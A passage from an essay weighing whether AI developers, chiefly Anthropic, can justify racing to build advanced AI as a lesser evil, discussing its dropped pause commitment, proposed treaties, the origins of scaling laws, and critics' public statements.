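| Win a treaty or an enforced pause | It would also bind developers who want to race | Governments have to agree, and check that others comply |

Coxon's campaigning got attention partly because he had resigned. His post had more than 110 million views by the next day, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was due to hold a briefing for senators the following week. But Axios reported that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it, and his support made it more credible partly because he had stayed. The episode therefore doesn't show that every worried employee should make the same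 choice.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport proposes a narrower change. He argues that the immediate danger comes from one type of system, an AI agent that has hacking tools and few safeguards and runs for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. That may be too optimistic, because customers value agents that can work longer without help. Still, a developer that pleads necessity for its whole programme should explain why it needs to build the most dangerous part. Newport also doubts that such agents can become superintelligent. If he is right, the plea has a more basic problem, because the rival isn't about to cause the catastrophe that the newcomer says it is trying to prevent.

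A treaty is the most promising alternative, and Karnofsky's claim about developers who want to race does not rule it out. A law against dumping waste in a river doesn't depend on factory owners wanting clean water. Karnofsky himself sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. A government can act quickly against a company in its own country. In June 2026, The Next Web reported, the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. A treaty would be much harder, because each country would need to know that the others were complying. Amodei's objection that nobody could enforce such an agreement is therefore serious, but Saunders thinks that governments should at least try to negotiate. Trying risks little compared with racing, and a treaty is certain to fail if nobody tries to negotiate one.

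A single company can make a treaty or a law more likely, even though it can't sign a treaty itself. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The centre also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If this is true, it damages the plea, since someone who helps to block a safer alternative can't then claim to have had no alternative.

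### Who sped up the race

Some of the people who now cite the AI race as a justification helped to start it. Before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. In 2020 he and three other future Anthropic founders were among the researchers who published "scaling laws", which describe how such models improve as their size, data and computing power increase.

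The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book on OpenAI that Amodei knew larger models might be more dangerous. He argued that OpenAI should therefore build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give careful researchers time to make them safe. Hao concludes that no other company was ready to spend so heavily on this approach until ChatGPT showed that it worked. Critics infer that safety-minded researchers created much of the danger they later cited as a reason to keep building.

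The researchers mainly answer that someone else would soon have done the same. That is hard to test, although Google had invented the underlying technology and had the money to develop it. An Anthropic employee has also called this kind of history one-sided, disputed Hao's reliability on the company, and defended the importance of its safety research. Both sides could be partly right, because others might have built such models anyway, but a few years later, and those years might have been valuable.

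The race example shows why this dispute doesn't settle what Anthropic should do now. Suppose the newcomer added 8 points of risk by joining. Six of these are permanent, because it showed investors what was possible and published methods that rivals copied. The other two would disappear if it left. Joining was a mistake, because it raised the total risk from 30% to 32%. But the newcomer should now stay, because if it left, the total would be the rival's original 30% plus the six permanent points, or 36%.

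Karnofsky's claim that withdrawal would cause only a slight slowdown concerns the two points that leaving would remove, so it doesn't answer a complaint about the other six. The newcomer is like the camper who carelessly let his campfire spread and was then right to burn a field. It can be justified in staying and still be accountable for having joined. A company that foresaw this could race first and then cite the danger it had created as a reason to stay, so it has to justify joining separately.

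Under Saunders's definition, a developer is racing when it thinks the world will be better off if it wins and, for that reason, does something that would otherwise be bad. This applies even if its own speed has no effect on anyone else's, so a company can't exempt itself from his principles merely by arguing that *r* is zero.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

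Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change.

- The evidence had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible".

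Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument from necessity. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem", but Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, denies that the race is a coordination problem. This disagreement affects what the company should promise. If rivals would slow down provided that others did, the company could help bring about a general pause by promising to pause on that condition. But if rivals want to race whatever happens, the condition will never be met, and only governments can stop them.

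Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a further reason for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. This pressure is a good argument against the old policy, but it is also a reason to distrust any developer's judgment of its own claim to be defending others, because the developer has just as much to lose if it decides that racing is no longer justified.

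The new policy sets out how to make such a plea. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, it may defend going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits its work has, and what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

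This is more than most people who plead necessity have to provide. But none of the four subjects expressly includes how much Anthropic's own progress speeds up its rivals, which is *r* in the race example. A report that doesn't estimate *r* could show that Anthropic is safer than its competitors without showing that its racing makes people safer. Using the word "unavoidably" for the other developers' risks also assumes what the company has to prove, namely that no treaty, law or pause could reduce them.

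Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control. If all of its competitors near the frontier can make such an argument, it will also delay to match their safety. This resembles Saunders's proposal that a developer should write down in advance when it would stop racing. But Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence of its lead is clear, so it may continue when in doubt. By contrast, a person who needs a lesser-evil justification would normally bear the burden of proof. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

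The change may have wronged some people even if pausing alone would have been a mistake. A commenter on the forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Karnofsky answers that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not adopt similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. If an engineer took a job there because she thought so, the company owes her an explanation that it doesn't owe the public. It owes her this even if racing was the right choice, just as the man who spent his last fifty pounds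 on an injured stranger still owed his sister an explanation.

### A lasting programme and who may approve it

The rescuer at the switch makes one decision in a few seconds, while a developer has months to think and decides again with each new model. The Israeli judges who ruled on interrogations distinguished between a defence for someone who improvises in an emergency and authority for a standing practice. An AI company can foresee its next model at least as well as the security service could foresee its next interrogation.

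Coxon made a similar objection. According to The Next Web, he said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities.

The developer's best answer is that the Israeli case concerned officials, who need a law before they may infringe anyone's rights. Private companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and no law forbids them to build better AI. But most legislators had never considered the risk, so we can infer little about it from the absence of a law. That absence may protect a company from prosecution without giving it any moral authority to put other people's lives at risk.

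Saunders's first principle is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at least to involve people with no money or power at stake. He recalls a discussion at OpenAI about AI systems in the company's highest risk category, "Critical". A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then committed not to release one unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough. Under Anthropic's February policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer usually decide, and the board and the trust must agree if the company relies heavily on marginal risk. Outside experts must review some reports, but they can't veto a model.

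On 19 November 2026 Anthropic began selling shares to the public. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised in a public offering. The money may help Anthropic compete with less careful rivals. But the sale also means that many more people will lose money if the company ever concludes that it should stop.

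The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers point out that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, yet "races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

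More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, groups that rarely agree. Jeff McMahan, whose account of liability has shaped much of the debate about defensive harm, also signed, but we can't tell from his signature which condition he thinks the company fails to meet.

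The signers' first charge is not enough to defeat the plea. Anyone who pleads necessity admits that the act is dangerous, so warning about a technology and building it are consistent if the alternative is worse. The charges about pledges and lobbying are more serious, because they concern whether the company is keeping safer options open. The centre also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. On the view Edwards explores, this would count against the plea if it showed that the company was building mainly for profit.

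Two months earlier, after Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson had answered similar criticism. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. That reply would answer only part of the November statement. Stronger safeguards make *a* smaller than *b*, but they leave open how much the race adds and who gave the company permission to run it.

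### What each result would require of a developer

A judge of this plea could reach any of the five results that apply to other defensive acts.

| Result | When it would apply | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong | The people at risk have agreed, or the risk is as small and as widely beneficial as that of careful driving | Keep checking that this is still true |
| A wrong without blame | The developer reasonably but wrongly believes that racing makes people safer | Stop relying on the belief once the evidence changes, and repair what it can |
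| A permissible act that leaves a debt | Racing lowers the risk by enough, and nothing milder would work | Explain itself to the public, reduce the risk as far as it can, and work for limits that would make racing unnecessary |
| A wrong that lies elsewhere or earlier | A reckless rival created the need to race, or the developer did so itself | Help governments to restrain the rival, or admit its own part and try to undo it |
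| A failed plea | The race adds too much risk, or a milder option would work | Stop making its systems more capable |

The hiker who broke into the cabin could pay for the window in spring, but a developer couldn't make amends after an extinction, because nobody would be left to receive compensation or an apology. A developer that relies on the third result therefore has to meet its obligations while the danger is still only a risk. For example, it could publish its estimates of *a*, *b* and *r* and let people who have no stake in the company challenge them.

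If the plea failed, a company would not necessarily have to close. Saunders thinks shutting a laboratory would be unrealistic and wouldn't help. He suggests it could instead stop trying to make its models more intelligent and work on making existing ones more reliable. It could still sell products and study safety, although it might lose customers to rivals that kept going. Karnofsky wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to commit to that in advance.
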